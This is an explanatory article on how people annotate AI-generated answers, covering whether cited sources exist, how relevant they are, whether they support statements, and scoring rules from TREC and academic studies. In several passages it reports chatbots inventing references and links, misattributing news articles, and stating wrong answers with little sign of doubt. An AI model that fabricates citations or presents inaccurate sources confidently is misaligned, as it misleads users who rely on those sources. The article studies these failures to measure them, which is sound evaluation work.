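# Human Annotation of AI-Generated Answers: Judging Sources, Support, Completeness and Quality

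## What annotators are asked to judge

In human annotation of AI-generated answers, people read an AI system's answer to a question, compare it with the sources it links to, and assign labels according to written guidelines. Researchers and companies use the labels to compare systems and estimate how often a system makes errors. Most of these systems are answer engines, products that search the web or a document collection and write an answer with citations.

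Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches for passages relevant to the question and a language model writes an answer from them. In *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval*, Gienapp, Scells and colleagues (2023) also describe the opposite order, in which the model writes first and the system then looks for documents to support the text.

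### One answer, five questions

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) includes a short reply to a question about the latest discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope. The first sentence of the reply describes the telescope's purpose and has no citation. According to the second, Webb took the first direct image of an exoplanet (a planet that orbits another star) and photographed the Pillars of Creation, a star-forming region in the Eagle Nebula. That sentence has two citations, one to NASA and one to CNN. The reply ends by saying that Webb will study the next "interstellar interloper", and cites another NASA page.

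Annotators may be asked to judge whether the cited sources exist. They can often check by clicking the link, but not always. Liu and colleagues' guidelines give paywalled pages and dead links the same label, "Article Not Accessible", and a dead link may mean that the page has moved or that it never existed.

Annotators also judge whether the pages are relevant to the question. All three concern the telescope. But the user wanted discoveries, and the interloper page is about observations that a team plans to make, so it is only loosely relevant.

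Annotators judge whether each source supports the statement that cites it. Liu and colleagues gave the three citations three different labels. The interloper page fully supports its sentence. The CNN page partially supports its sentence, because it covers the Pillars but not the exoplanet. The NASA exoplanet page looks like the best match but gives no support, because researchers used Webb to confirm that a planet exists, whereas the answer claims the planet was photographed.

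Annotators may be asked whether an answer leaves out anything important. They cannot judge this from the answer alone, so someone has to decide separately what a good answer contains, usually by listing short pieces of information called nuggets. Liu and colleagues did not ask their annotators about missing content.

Annotators rated how far they agreed that the response was "a helpful and informative answer to the query", using a five-point scale. The interface hid the citations at this step, so a well-written response could get the top rating even if its citations were poor.

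An answer can easily do well on one of these judgements and badly on another. If the telescope reply were cut down to its last sentence, its citation would be flawless, but the reader would learn of no discovery. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar case from a conversational system. The user asks in what era the British Invasion in music happened, and the system replies that groups such as the Beatles and the Kinks were at the forefront of it. The source contains almost the same words, so the reply counts as fully supported, but it doesn't tell the user the era. An answer can also give an invented reference for a statement that is correct and useful.

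### Support and truth

Rashkin and colleagues explicitly told their annotators to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy. The annotators only had to decide whether one could fairly write "according to the document" followed by the statement. Rashkin and colleagues treated judging source quality as a separate task. Liu and colleagues defend the same restriction on practical grounds. They argue that it is hard to establish whether all but the simplest statements are true, whereas a reader with a working citation can look at the source and decide how far to trust it.

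The restriction lets well-cited falsehoods through. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about bixonimania, an eye condition they had invented. By that April, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing it as real, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it. If one of those chatbots had cited a preprint, the source would have been real, relevant and supportive of the statement. An annotator who saw only the passage on symptoms would have had no reason to object, though one who read further might have, because at least one of the papers included a line admitting that the whole thing was made up.

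A statement can also be true but unsupported. Liu and colleagues require a citation even for "The sky is blue", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a large evaluation in which a sentence with no citation automatically counts as unsupported. The paper's sample answer, on the social impact of sport, includes an uncited sentence about the effect of the American law Title IX on women's participation, which counts as unsupported whether or not it is true.

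A support label describes how two texts relate. Its value to a reader depends on the source, and Liu and colleagues concede that users may not open it.

### The unit and the scale

Organisers must first decide how much text each label covers. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge a whole response at once, so a single unsupported detail fails the entire response. Liu and colleagues had annotators judge each sentence separately, but one sentence can still contain several claims. Their example is a sentence stating that cups can be made of glass or plastic, with a link after each material. Each link may support only one of those two claims.

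Annotators can judge support for atomic claims, meaning statements too small to divide further, rather than for whole sentences. In *ExpertQA* (2023), a set of questions and answers curated by subject experts, annotators judge support claim by claim. Liu and colleagues point out, however, that linguists have no clear definition of a claim. Two people may split the same sentence differently and so label different things, though they would more easily agree on where the sentence ends.

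Small units also lose meaning when taken out of context. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of the reply "he was 25 years old". An annotator can check it only after reading the earlier turns and working out that "he" is George Harrison and that 25 was his age when his first solo album was released.

A study also has to decide how much of the source annotators check each statement against. In *Where did you get that?* (2025), a study of summaries written for analysts, annotators compare one summary sentence with one source sentence and its immediate neighbours. Liu and colleagues gave their annotators the whole web page. If the evidence for a statement lies three paragraphs further down, annotators could judge it supported when they see the whole page but unsupported when they see only those few sentences.

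Then comes the scale. It may be binary (yes or no), graded (several ordered levels) or pairwise (which of two answers is better). A pairwise scale produces a ranking, but it cannot reveal that both answers are bad. Between binary and graded scales the hard case is partial support, and here the wording of the guidelines settles the result. Consider the CNN link in the telescope answer again:

- Liu and colleagues have a middle level for it, partial support.
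- Under the rule of Rashkin and colleagues, any unsupported information means "not fully attributable", so it fails.
- In *Where did you get that?*, "Support" covers statements that the source backs wholly or in part, so it passes.

None of these three outcomes comes from a misreading. Figures for "supported statements" from different studies are therefore not comparable without checking how each study counted half-supported statements.

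### Guidelines and annotators

Guidelines also specify what annotators may skip. Liu and colleagues asked for a citation on every statement about the external world, which exempts questions and commands. "The moon landing was staged" needs a citation, but "I believe that the moon landing was staged" does not, because it reports the belief of an unknown speaker. Their guidelines also include labels for awkward cases, such as statements too garbled to judge and sources that both support and refute a statement. Without these labels, annotators would have to mark such cases as "no support", and they would look like ordinary failures.

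Budget also affects the judging rules. At the TREC evaluation that Upadhyay and colleagues describe, annotators checked only the first document cited by each sentence, so a sentence with a poor first citation and an excellent second one would score poorly.

Liu and colleagues hired 34 crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Candidates read the guidelines and judged five sample answers, and the researchers sent each of them personal feedback before admitting those who did well. Workers were paid a dollar for each answer with citations, which took about four minutes to judge. This arrangement suits tasks in which workers compare a sentence with a page.

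Crowdsourcing suits medicine less well. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025) covers patients' questions about their hospital stays. Three medical students judged each of 2,800 AI answers separately on whether it answered the question, used the evidence, and used medical knowledge. A crowd worker could attempt the first two judgments, but the third requires someone with medical knowledge.

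Users can also judge answers, through ratings or clicks. Gienapp and colleagues warn that such feedback often comes from uncontrolled conditions and is hard to reproduce. But users have an advantage over hired annotators because they know what they wanted to find out.

Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports*, regard relevance as an opinion, not a fact, and conclude that whoever wrote the question should also judge the documents. They extend this view to nuggets. Their approach requires the same person to be available again, possibly months later, which is impossible when no one person wrote the question. For the 2025 evaluation, Upadhyay and colleagues used software to merge clusters of related search queries into long, many-sided questions, so the annotators had to judge on behalf of an imagined asker.

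### Cranfield and TREC

The practice of having the person who asked a question judge the answers goes back to the first experiments on search. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, describes a failure from the 1950s, when two groups comparing library catalogues separately judged which documents answered 98 requests. Their judgements differed considerably because one group took a more liberal view of relevance. Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, saw the problem and decided to centralise the judging for his own experiments.

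For his second Cranfield collection, in the 1960s, Cleverdon wrote to researchers about around 200 of their recent papers. He asked them to state the problem each paper addressed as a question and to rate each of the paper's references from 1 to 5 for relevance to that question. His students then checked all 1,400 documents in the collection against all the questions (a little over 220) and went back to the researchers with any further candidates. The result had the three parts of what researchers now call a test collection: documents, questions, and relevance judgements that connect them. Voorhees (2002), in *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation*, says the purpose of a test collection is to compare search methods with more control and at lower cost than a study of live users.

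By 1990 the existing collections were too small to convince companies that ran search services. In 1991 the US defence research agency DARPA asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to build a large one. NIST added a workshop, which in 1992 became the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly campaign in which research groups run their systems on the same documents and questions. According to the article *TREC* in *Communications of the ACM*, a standard collection has 50 questions and 800,000 to a million documents, too many documents for anyone to read in full. NIST's annotators therefore read only a pool, typically the top 100 documents from each participating system, and the scoring treats everything outside the pool as not relevant.

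Even so, judging a typical TREC task takes six trained contractors two to four weeks, as Soboroff (2024) estimates in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. The expense is justified because anybody can then reuse the judgements to score a new search system in minutes, without hiring annotators.

### When systems began to write

Judgements of ranked documents can be reused because the documents don't change. *A Workbench for Autograding Retrieve/Generate Systems* (2024) notes that old judgements stay valid only while systems return passages without changing the text, and that a system that writes may produce a slightly different reply on each run. Gienapp and colleagues add that evaluators can no longer assume, as they could with ranked lists, that anything unjudged is not relevant. If every answer is new, none has been judged, so all of them would count as not relevant.

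When a question gets a new answer, annotators can reuse earlier judgements about the source passages, because the passages do not change. They can also reuse the list of nuggets, because it depends on the question and not on any particular answer. They have to match the nuggets to the answer, and the answer to its citations, again for each new answer.

The number of questions has also grown. Annotators at Cranfield judged only relevance. Mayfield and colleagues want to establish whether every generated report includes the required information, expresses it accurately, cites the collection properly, and fits together into a useful form. They leave the last of these to other researchers. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) describes their scheme for the other three as a series of eight yes-or-no judgements, small enough for an annotator to make one at a time.

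Scoring can combine judgments that annotators make separately. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), which covers a TREC task on written reports, a nugget counts as covered only if the sentence containing it is also supported by its citations. This requirement is sensible for reports written for analysts, but a system gets the same zero whether it leaves a fact out or includes it with a citation that doesn't support it.

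Mayfield and colleagues do not include the existence of the source among their four requirements. That requirement is hardly needed at TREC, where participants in the evaluation that Upadhyay and colleagues describe had to tie all their evidence to passages in one fixed collection, each with its own identifier. Answer engines on the open web have no such list.

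## Judging whether a source is genuine and relevant

On the open web, checking a source starts with opening the link. If a page appears, the annotator compares its title, author, publisher and date with what the answer claims about it, and only then judges what it has to do with the question. Sources can fail before that last step in five ways:

- An invented reference has no page or publication behind it.
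- A dead link points to a page that used to exist.
- A real source can come with wrong details, such as the wrong author, date or web address.
- A copy has the right text but sits on a different site from the one that first published it.
- Some pages exist but the annotator cannot open them, usually because of a paywall or a block on visitors.

Annotators can't tell an invented page from a dead one by clicking the link, because both give an error. They also can't detect wrong details or a copied page this way, because those pages open normally.

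### Does the source exist?

When a link fails, the annotator can look up the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) automated this check for links from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic systems. They called a failed link stale if the archive had a copy from any date, and hallucinated if it had none. Across ten systems answering the same research questions, between 5.4% and 18.5% of links failed, and between 3.0% and 13.3% of links failed and had no archived copy.

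Developers need to know whether a failed link once led to a real page, because that tells them what to fix. OpenAI's deep research agent searches in many steps and then writes a long report. About 10.1% of its links failed, but about two thirds of those led to pages that had once existed, which suggests an out-of-date search index. Only 5.4% of GPT-4.1's links failed, but the archive had no copy of any of those pages, which suggests that the model made the links up.

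The archive is incomplete, though, so a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it counts as hallucinated. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, mainly because they left out blocked pages, but this error raises the rates. An annotator working by hand can also search the site for the title, in case the page has moved.

Papers and books take more searching. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, checked every reference in six literature reviews that GPT-4o had written. They started with Google Scholar. If nothing matched, they searched for the full author list, then the full title, and then repeated the process in Google, Scopus, PubMed and WorldCat. Finally, they looked through the journal issue where the paper should have appeared and searched the publisher's website. Checking the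 journal issue is useful because databases can miss real papers, while an issue's table of contents is fixed.

Databases can also list papers that don't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of four large collections of papers, reports more than 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone, and its analysis of Google Scholar suggests that some of them already have entries there. A search result is therefore not enough, and the annotator has to find the paper itself or at least the publisher's record of it.

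### Do the details match?

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it. One model gave the exact title of a real study on fat tissue and the heart, but the identification number of a paper on orthodontics. Anyone who followed the number would have reached a genuine page and could have found the mistake only by comparing titles.

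Among references whose title and identifier led to the same real paper, the journal was correct in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the first author was usually right and the model had invented the rest. An annotator who checks only the title, the journal and the first author would miss this error, which was the most common one.

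The share of references counted as genuine depends heavily on how strict a match the annotation rule requires. Linardon and colleagues counted a reference as genuine if its title and authors closely matched a real publication, even when the volume, page range or identifier was wrong, and recorded those errors separately. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, 30.9% of all responses named a real paper with a working identifier, but only 14.9% were correct in every field. A stricter rule can also reveal large differences between models that look equal under a lenient one. Claude Opus 4.6 gave real papers in 77.6% of responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76.6%, but their references were fully correct in 54.6% and 19.9% of responses, respectively.

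The lenient rule suits a reader who only wants to find the paper, but someone who pastes the reference into a bibliography needs the strict one. Annotators can serve both readers by labeling separately whether the source exists and whether its details are right.

A retracted paper passes all these checks because it exists and its title and authors match. Annotators also have to look for a retraction notice, and guidelines should give them a label for retracted papers.

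### News articles and their copies

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested by hand whether AI search tools could identify news articles. It published the results in Columbia Journalism Review that March as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and chose one excerpt from each article, using only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results. They gave every excerpt to eight tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

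The researchers then judged whether each response had the right article, the right publisher and the right address, and gave it one of six labels:

- *Correct*: all three were right.
- *Correct but Incomplete*: some were right and the rest were missing.
- *Partially Incorrect*: some were right and others wrong.
- *Completely Incorrect*: all three were wrong or missing.
- *Not Provided*: the tool gave no information.
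- *Crawler Blocked*: the publisher had asked the tool's crawler, the program that collects web pages, to stay out.

The last label overlaps with the others because it describes the publisher's settings, not the response. For example, Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked it.

Together the tools answered more than 60% of queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 responses. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times out of 200. For Grok 3, 154 of 200 citations led to error pages, often even when it had identified the article correctly. In those cases, an annotator who stopped at the error page would wrongly record the source as invented, when only its URL was.

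The researchers also found that Perplexity Pro linked to syndicated versions (copies that another site republishes by agreement) of three of the ten *Texas Tribune* articles, and that the free version of Perplexity cited an unofficial copy of one. The Tow Center counts this as a failure, which makes sense from the publisher's side because the publisher loses both credit and visitors. For a reader who wants to check a statement, a syndicated copy usually works just as well, but an unofficial copy is riskier because someone may have altered it or missed a later correction. If copies have a separate label, each study can decide how to count them.

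These error rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because people rarely paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from, the researchers ran each excerpt only once per tool, and all eight products have changed since early 2025. The design's one real strength is that the researchers knew the right answer in advance, unlike annotators of ordinary answers.

### Pages that will not open

Suppose two systems each give 20 citations. System A cites mostly journals. Of its citations, 12 lead to pages that open and match the citation, 7 lead to paywalled pages, and 1 is invented. System B cites free websites. Of its citations, 16 lead to pages that open and match, and 4 are invented. System A's share of genuine sources depends on the guidelines for labeling the 7 paywalled pages.

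| Rule for pages the annotator cannot open | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Leave them out | 12 of 13 (92%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Count them as genuine if the publisher's public record confirms them | 19 of 20 (95%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

System B wins under the first rule and loses under the other two, although it invents four times as many sources.

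Rao and colleagues had a similar problem with Reddit, which limits automated visits. In one experiment, their software could not check the 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links that went there. The researchers opened a few by hand, found that they worked, and counted all the Reddit links as live. That gave GPT-5.1 a failure rate of 8.47%, slightly lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 9.38%. Excluding the Reddit links would raise GPT-5.1's rate to 10.36%, slightly higher than Claude's, and counting them all as failures would raise it to 26.71%.

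Blocked pages are too common to treat as exceptions. In *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach et al., 2025), a test of answers to questions about climate change, up to half of the sources were inaccessible to the checking software. Claude Opus 4.1 had the most valid citations and the highest rate of paywalled ones, which the researchers think were probably peer-reviewed papers. A rule that fails paywalled pages would therefore penalize a system for citing journals.

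Most pages that block software exist. Rao and colleagues used an automated browser to retry 600 links that their tool could not classify. Of these, 32% displayed normally, 57% showed a paywall or other barrier on a working site, and 11% were dead. A person with a library subscription could have opened some of the blocked pages.

If a study leaves out pages that annotators can't open, a system could raise its score by citing pages that nobody can check. Looking for the publisher's record takes longer but shows whether the source exists, since journals usually show the title, authors and abstract to everyone. The annotator still hasn't read the page, so they can't judge whether it supports the statement. Whichever rule a study adopts, it should report how many pages the annotators couldn't open, so that readers can work out the score under the other rules.

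### How often references are invented

Topaz and colleagues classified 24,518 responses from 26 models released between March 2023 and May 2026. Of these responses, 55.4% named a paper that does not seem to exist. The share was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Software searched four indexes for each title, and people reviewed every possible match.

Those rates probably overstate what users see. The models had no web search, and 50 of the 69 passages came from published papers in which the missing reference was itself invented, so most passages had no known right answer. But Columbia Journalism Review later found that even chatbots that can search the web do so inconsistently, and when they don't search, their references can come only from the model's memory.

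The rate of invented references also depends on whether a study counts refusals in the total. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate across all responses, 10.2%, but it declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time. When it did give one, the reference was invented 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, did better by that measure, at 13.0%. Declining is still the right behaviour when a model can't give a correct reference, so a report should include both rates.

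Systems that search the web invent links less often than models without search, but they still invent some. Rao and colleagues found no trace in the archive of 4.8% of links from models with ordinary web search, against 10.7% for the two deep research agents. Most of that gap comes from Google's agent, at 13.3%, while OpenAI's had 3.5%. Huebscher and colleagues report 10% to 25% for models without search, but they counted every invalid address as hallucinated, so some of those may be dead links.

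Studies in which people checked each reference are much smaller. Kang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, asked five chatbots ten questions parents have about surgery for a congenital condition. Two reviewers looked for every reference in PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and the Chinese database CNKI, and settled disagreements by checking the original sources. DeepSeek had invented 33% of its references and the Chinese chatbot Zhipu Qingyan 24%. The reviewers could verify all the references from OpenEvidence, a specialised medical system. The paper appeared in July 2026, but the answers date from April 2025.

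Gemini 2.5 Pro also invented no references in that study, but 85% of its references named clinical guidelines too vaguely for anyone to check a particular passage. The reviewers put these in a separate category. If they had only been able to label references "real" or "invented", Gemini would have looked as good as OpenEvidence.

It can also be hard to tell an invented source from a real one cited with errors. *AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025) tested three chatbots on 93 questions about stem cell research. ChatGPT produced 5 invented articles and Grok 3 produced 15. ChatGPT's invented titles were shortened or slightly changed versions of real ones, and four of the five had no journal or year. Another annotator might reasonably have labelled them as real papers with wrong details. Most of Grok 3's were complete references with an author, a year and a journal, which look more convincing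 to a reader.

### Two scales for relevance

After confirming that a source is real, the annotator judges how relevant it is to the question. Two evaluations at TREC 2025 used quite different scales for this.

In the evaluation that Upadhyay and colleagues ran, a language model first split each long question into short parts, and people reviewed and corrected the list. The question about the social impact of sport has nine parts, including athletes' pay, inclusion, business influence and advances in equipment. Annotators then labelled each passage by how many parts it covered:

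- 0, irrelevant: the passage has nothing to do with the question.
- 1, related: it gives general information but nothing specific.
- 2, relevant: it addresses one part.
- 3, highly relevant: it addresses two or three parts.
- 4, perfectly relevant: it addresses four or more parts.

Broader passages score higher on the scale. In the published examples, a passage about how sport reflects society's values gets a 2 because it covers only societal impact. Another, which reads like a college course outline and moves quickly from scholarships to racial integration to big business, gets a 4. A passage that covered only athletes' pay would get a 2, however well it did so.

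Counting parts also takes subjective judgment, because annotators have to decide how much a passage must say about a part before it counts, and the parts can overlap, as athletes' pay and business influence do. In the published explanation, for example, the course outline is credited with four topics but not with inclusion, although inclusion is on the list and the passage discusses Jackie Robinson's entry into baseball. The label would be 4 either way, but such a choice would change the label of a passage nearer a boundary. The number of parts in the question also matters, since no passage can score 4 on a question with only three.

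Upadhyay and colleagues gave the model judges a stricter version of the annotators' scale. A brief mention did not count, and a passage lost one or two levels for including irrelevant material. The passage about society's values ends with an advertisement for an essay-writing service, so it could drop from 2 to 1 under this penalty, which the annotators' scale does not have.

The annotators in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* judged news articles by the place they would have in a written report:

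- *Very valuable* (3 points): the information is central and belongs in the report's lead paragraph.
- *Valuable* (1 point): the information is central and belongs in the report, but less prominently.
- *Topical* (0 points): the article only touches on the topic, perhaps in a single sentence.
- *Irrelevant* (0 points): the article has nothing to do with the topic.

One sample request is for a report on how the Incas built Machu Picchu. An article about a new theory of how the builders fitted the stones might be very valuable, and a travel piece that mentions the walls in passing would be topical. An article on another subject that only links to a Machu Picchu story under "More articles you might be interested in" is irrelevant under the guidelines. This rule is useful because a keyword search would find that article.

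This scale scores articles by importance, so an article on a single theory can earn all 3 points, whereas it might get only a 2 on the other scale. It also gives lead material much more weight, since one very valuable article counts as much as three valuable ones.

Relevance is hard to judge because the annotator has to imagine the report, and what belongs in its first paragraph depends on the reader. An archaeologist planning fieldwork would want a different opening from a tourist. The organisers described the reader in each request, and in 11 cases they paired the same problem statement with two different readers. But annotators gave each article only one relevance label per problem statement, regardless of the reader. The boundary between valuable and topical matters most, because neither topical nor irrelevant articles count.

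### Relevance, authority and usefulness

A relevant source need not be authoritative. An anonymous forum post may answer the question exactly when a government page on the same subject does not. Usefulness differs from both relevance and authority because it depends on what the reader already has and can understand. A relevant source is of little use if it repeats four articles the reader already has, or if it is too technical for them.

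Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) score these qualities separately in *SourceBench*. They collected 100 queries, 20 from each of five existing datasets that range from shopping requests to debatable questions, and gathered 3,996 sources from 12 systems. Each source gets a score from 1 to 5 on eight measures.

| Measure | What earns a 5 | What earns a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Answers the query with no further searching | Irrelevant, wrong language or technical failure |
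| Factual accuracy | Claims cite primary sources | Demonstrably false or dangerous claims |
| Objectivity | Neutral tone, several viewpoints | Propaganda |
| Freshness | Updated within about a year | More than ten years old and now wrong |
| Author accountability | Named author with credentials | Fake author |
| Ownership | Address, leadership and funding disclosed | Owner deliberately hidden |
| Domain authority | Government, university or established brand | Known scam or disinformation site |
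| Layout | No intrusive advertising | Unusable page |

GPT-5 came first overall with 89.1 out of 100, mostly because its sources scored well on accuracy, ownership and authority. It scored 3.92 on relevance, slightly below a plain Google search at 3.95 and well below the search tool Gensee at 4.44. A single score for source quality would not show that GPT-5's sources were more reputable but answered the query less directly.

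Some of the rules are crude. Every government or university page gets a 5 for authority, whatever its subject. A page from 2012 gets a 5 for freshness if someone updated it in 2025, even if the update changed nothing important. A page that fails to open gets the same relevance score as a page on the wrong subject, so the score still mixes technical failures with irrelevant sources.

Two graduate students graded only 45 pages, and a language model, given some of those pages as worked examples, scored the 3,996 sources. Jin and colleagues write that the model stayed within 0.5 points of the human graders on every measure, but their table shows average errors of 0.56 for relevance, 0.54 for ownership and 0.91 for freshness. They measured these errors on the same 45 pages they had used to tune the model. Random errors would mostly cancel out over thousands of sources, but a consistent bias toward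 certain kinds of site would not, and 45 pages are too few to rule one out.

That matters for the ranking because the systems from sixth to twelfth place are less than two points apart. Gensee came third, 0.3 points ahead of GPT-4o, and one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes it. GPT-5's lead of almost six points is harder to dismiss.

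## Judging whether a source supports the statement

Once annotators have the right page open, they compare it with the statement that cites it. Most guidelines for this step use the "according to the document" test from Rashkin and colleagues' framework, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement passes if an ordinary listener would agree with it when "according to the document" is added to the beginning.

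Liu and colleagues split the test into two questions. Annotators first work out what information the statement gives, using the user's question and the rest of the answer but ignoring the sources. They then open the source and decide whether that information is true according to it. Separating the questions is sensible because someone who has just read the source may take a vague statement to mean whatever the source says.

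The first question matters most for sentences that mean little on their own. In one example from the guidelines, a user asks whether it is wrong to exaggerate in a letter of recommendation, and the answer begins "Yes, it is wrong." The source has to support the claim that exaggerating in such a letter is wrong.

### Recall, precision and F1

Liu and colleagues' procedure for judging support has four steps:

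1. The researchers split the answer into sentences and assign to each sentence the citations that appear in it.
2. The annotator removes sentences that need no evidence, such as "Would you like to learn more?" The interface keeps every sentence that has a citation.
3. The annotator labels each citation as giving full, partial or no support. For full or partial support, they also copy in the shortest passage from the page that justifies the label.
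4. If a sentence has several citations, the annotator imagines merging the cited pages into one and decides whether that page would fully support the sentence.

The labels give two scores:

- *Citation recall* is the number of fully supported statements divided by the number of statements that need evidence.
- *Citation precision* is the number of citations that count as supporting their statements divided by the total number of citations.

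An answer that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall, but its precision would be close to zero. Liu and colleagues therefore combine the two scores into one, called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. If precision is 90% and recall is 10%, F1 is 18%, while the ordinary average is 50%.

A citation that fully supports its sentence always counts towards precision. A citation that partially supports it counts only if the sentence's citations together fully support it and no single citation does. Liu and colleagues included these partial citations because they didn't want to penalise systems for combining information from several pages.

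Suppose someone asks why they should take up cycling, and an answer engine replies with three sentences (the first adapts an example from Liu and colleagues):

- "Cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol." This cites page A, which covers only cardiovascular health, and page B, which covers only cholesterol.
- "People who cycle regularly also sleep better." This cites page C, which reports exactly that, and page D, a guide to repairing punctures.
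- "Cycling costs less than driving." This has no citation.

All three sentences need evidence. Pages A and B together fully support the sentence on health, and page C fully supports the one on sleep, so recall is 2 out of 3, or 67%. Of the four citations, page C counts because it gives full support, and pages A and B count because neither gives full support alone but together they do. The puncture guide doesn't count, so precision is 3 out of 4, or 75%, and F1 is 71%.

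The condition on partial support can have odd effects. If the engine dropped page A, page B would stop counting too, because nothing would then fully support the sentence on health. Recall and precision would both fall to 33%. If page A instead covered cholesterol as well, page B would stop counting because it would be redundant. Precision would fall from 75% to 50%, even though the answer would have a better source.

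### Half credit and all-or-nothing rules

TREC's 2024 evaluation of retrieval-augmented generation used a simpler rule, which gave a citation 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*). Weighted precision divides the points by the number of citations judged, and weighted recall divides them by the number of sentences in the answer.

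Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, each typically 500 to 1,000 characters long, and the organisers didn't have the resources for annotators to read them all. To cover more questions, they had annotators judge only the first citation in each sentence, as in the 2025 evaluation. In the cycling answer, annotators would read pages A and C, which earn 0.5 and 1. Weighted precision is 1.5 out of 2, or 75%, and weighted recall is 1.5 out of 3, or 50%.

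If the engine had listed the puncture guide before page C, the sentence on sleep would have received no credit and the scores would have dropped to 25% and 17%, even though the reader would have had the same links and nobody would open the guide.

Judging one citation per sentence also means that any gap between weighted precision and weighted recall comes entirely from uncited sentences. The run ldilab_gpt_4o, for example, scored 0.698 for weighted precision and 0.445 for weighted recall, which suggests that roughly a third of its sentences had no citation.

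RAGTIME, the TREC task on written reports, has the strictest rule. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, a sentence counts as supported only if each document it cites fully supports it on its own. The sentence on health fails because neither page it cites covers both benefits, and the sentence on sleep fails because it cites the puncture guide. The sentence on cost has no citation, which leaves the whole answer with a score of zero.

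| Rule | Sentence on health | Sentence on sleep | Sentence on cost | Score for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Supported by A and B together | Supported by C | Unsupported | Recall 67%, precision 75% |
| TREC 2024 | 0.5 (only A judged) | 1 (only C judged) | 0 | Weighted recall 50%, weighted precision 75% |
| RAGTIME | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Sentence support 0% |

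RAGTIME's organisers give no credit for partial support because the label does not record which part of the sentence lacks evidence. This is a fair objection to a partial label used alone, but Liu and colleagues' fourth step mostly resolves it by having the annotator check whether the other pages fill the gap. A reader could verify the whole sentence about health by opening both links, so a score of zero seems too harsh. The RAGTIME rule saves annotators a step, though, and it may suit organisers who want systems to write one claim per sentence and cite only what they need.

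How partial support is scored also makes a large difference with real labels. In 2024, NIST's annotators assigned 6,742 support labels without seeing a model's suggestion: 2,752 full, 1,652 partial and 2,338 none. These citations score 41% if partial support earns no credit, 53% if it earns half credit and 65% if it earns full credit.

### What studies have found since 2023

Liu and colleagues collected their answers in February and March 2023, when answer engines were new. They put 1,450 queries to each of four systems: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The queries ranged from old Google searches to new Reddit posts and essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. According to 34 crowd workers, citations fully supported 51.5% of statements on average, and 74.5% of citations supported the statement they were attached to. Most answers had only one annotator, but in a sample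 where each answer had three, pairs of annotators agreed on the support label 82% of the time.

YouChat accounts for much of the low recall. Citations fully supported only 11.1% of its statements, compared with 58.7% for Bing Chat, 67.6% for NeevaAI and 68.7% for Perplexity. Without YouChat, average recall would have been 65%. Recall also varied with the type of question. It averaged 63.4% on Google searches with a short answer in Wikipedia, but 44.3% on the Oxford essay questions, which rarely have an answer that a system can copy from a page.

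Bing Chat had the highest precision, at 89.5%, and its sentences were also the closest to the wording of the pages they cited. A system can easily pass a support test by copying its sources, but copying doesn't necessarily help the user. Annotators rated the systems with higher precision as less useful.

The later studies replaced most of the annotators with models. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built SourceCheckup, a system in which GPT-4 writes medical questions, splits the answers into statements and judges whether the sources support them. They tested five models in January 2024 on 1,200 questions drawn from Mayo Clinic pages, the doctors' reference site UpToDate and a Reddit forum. GPT-4 with web search did best. Its sources supported 69.4% of its statements, but only 54.3% of its responses had support for every statement.

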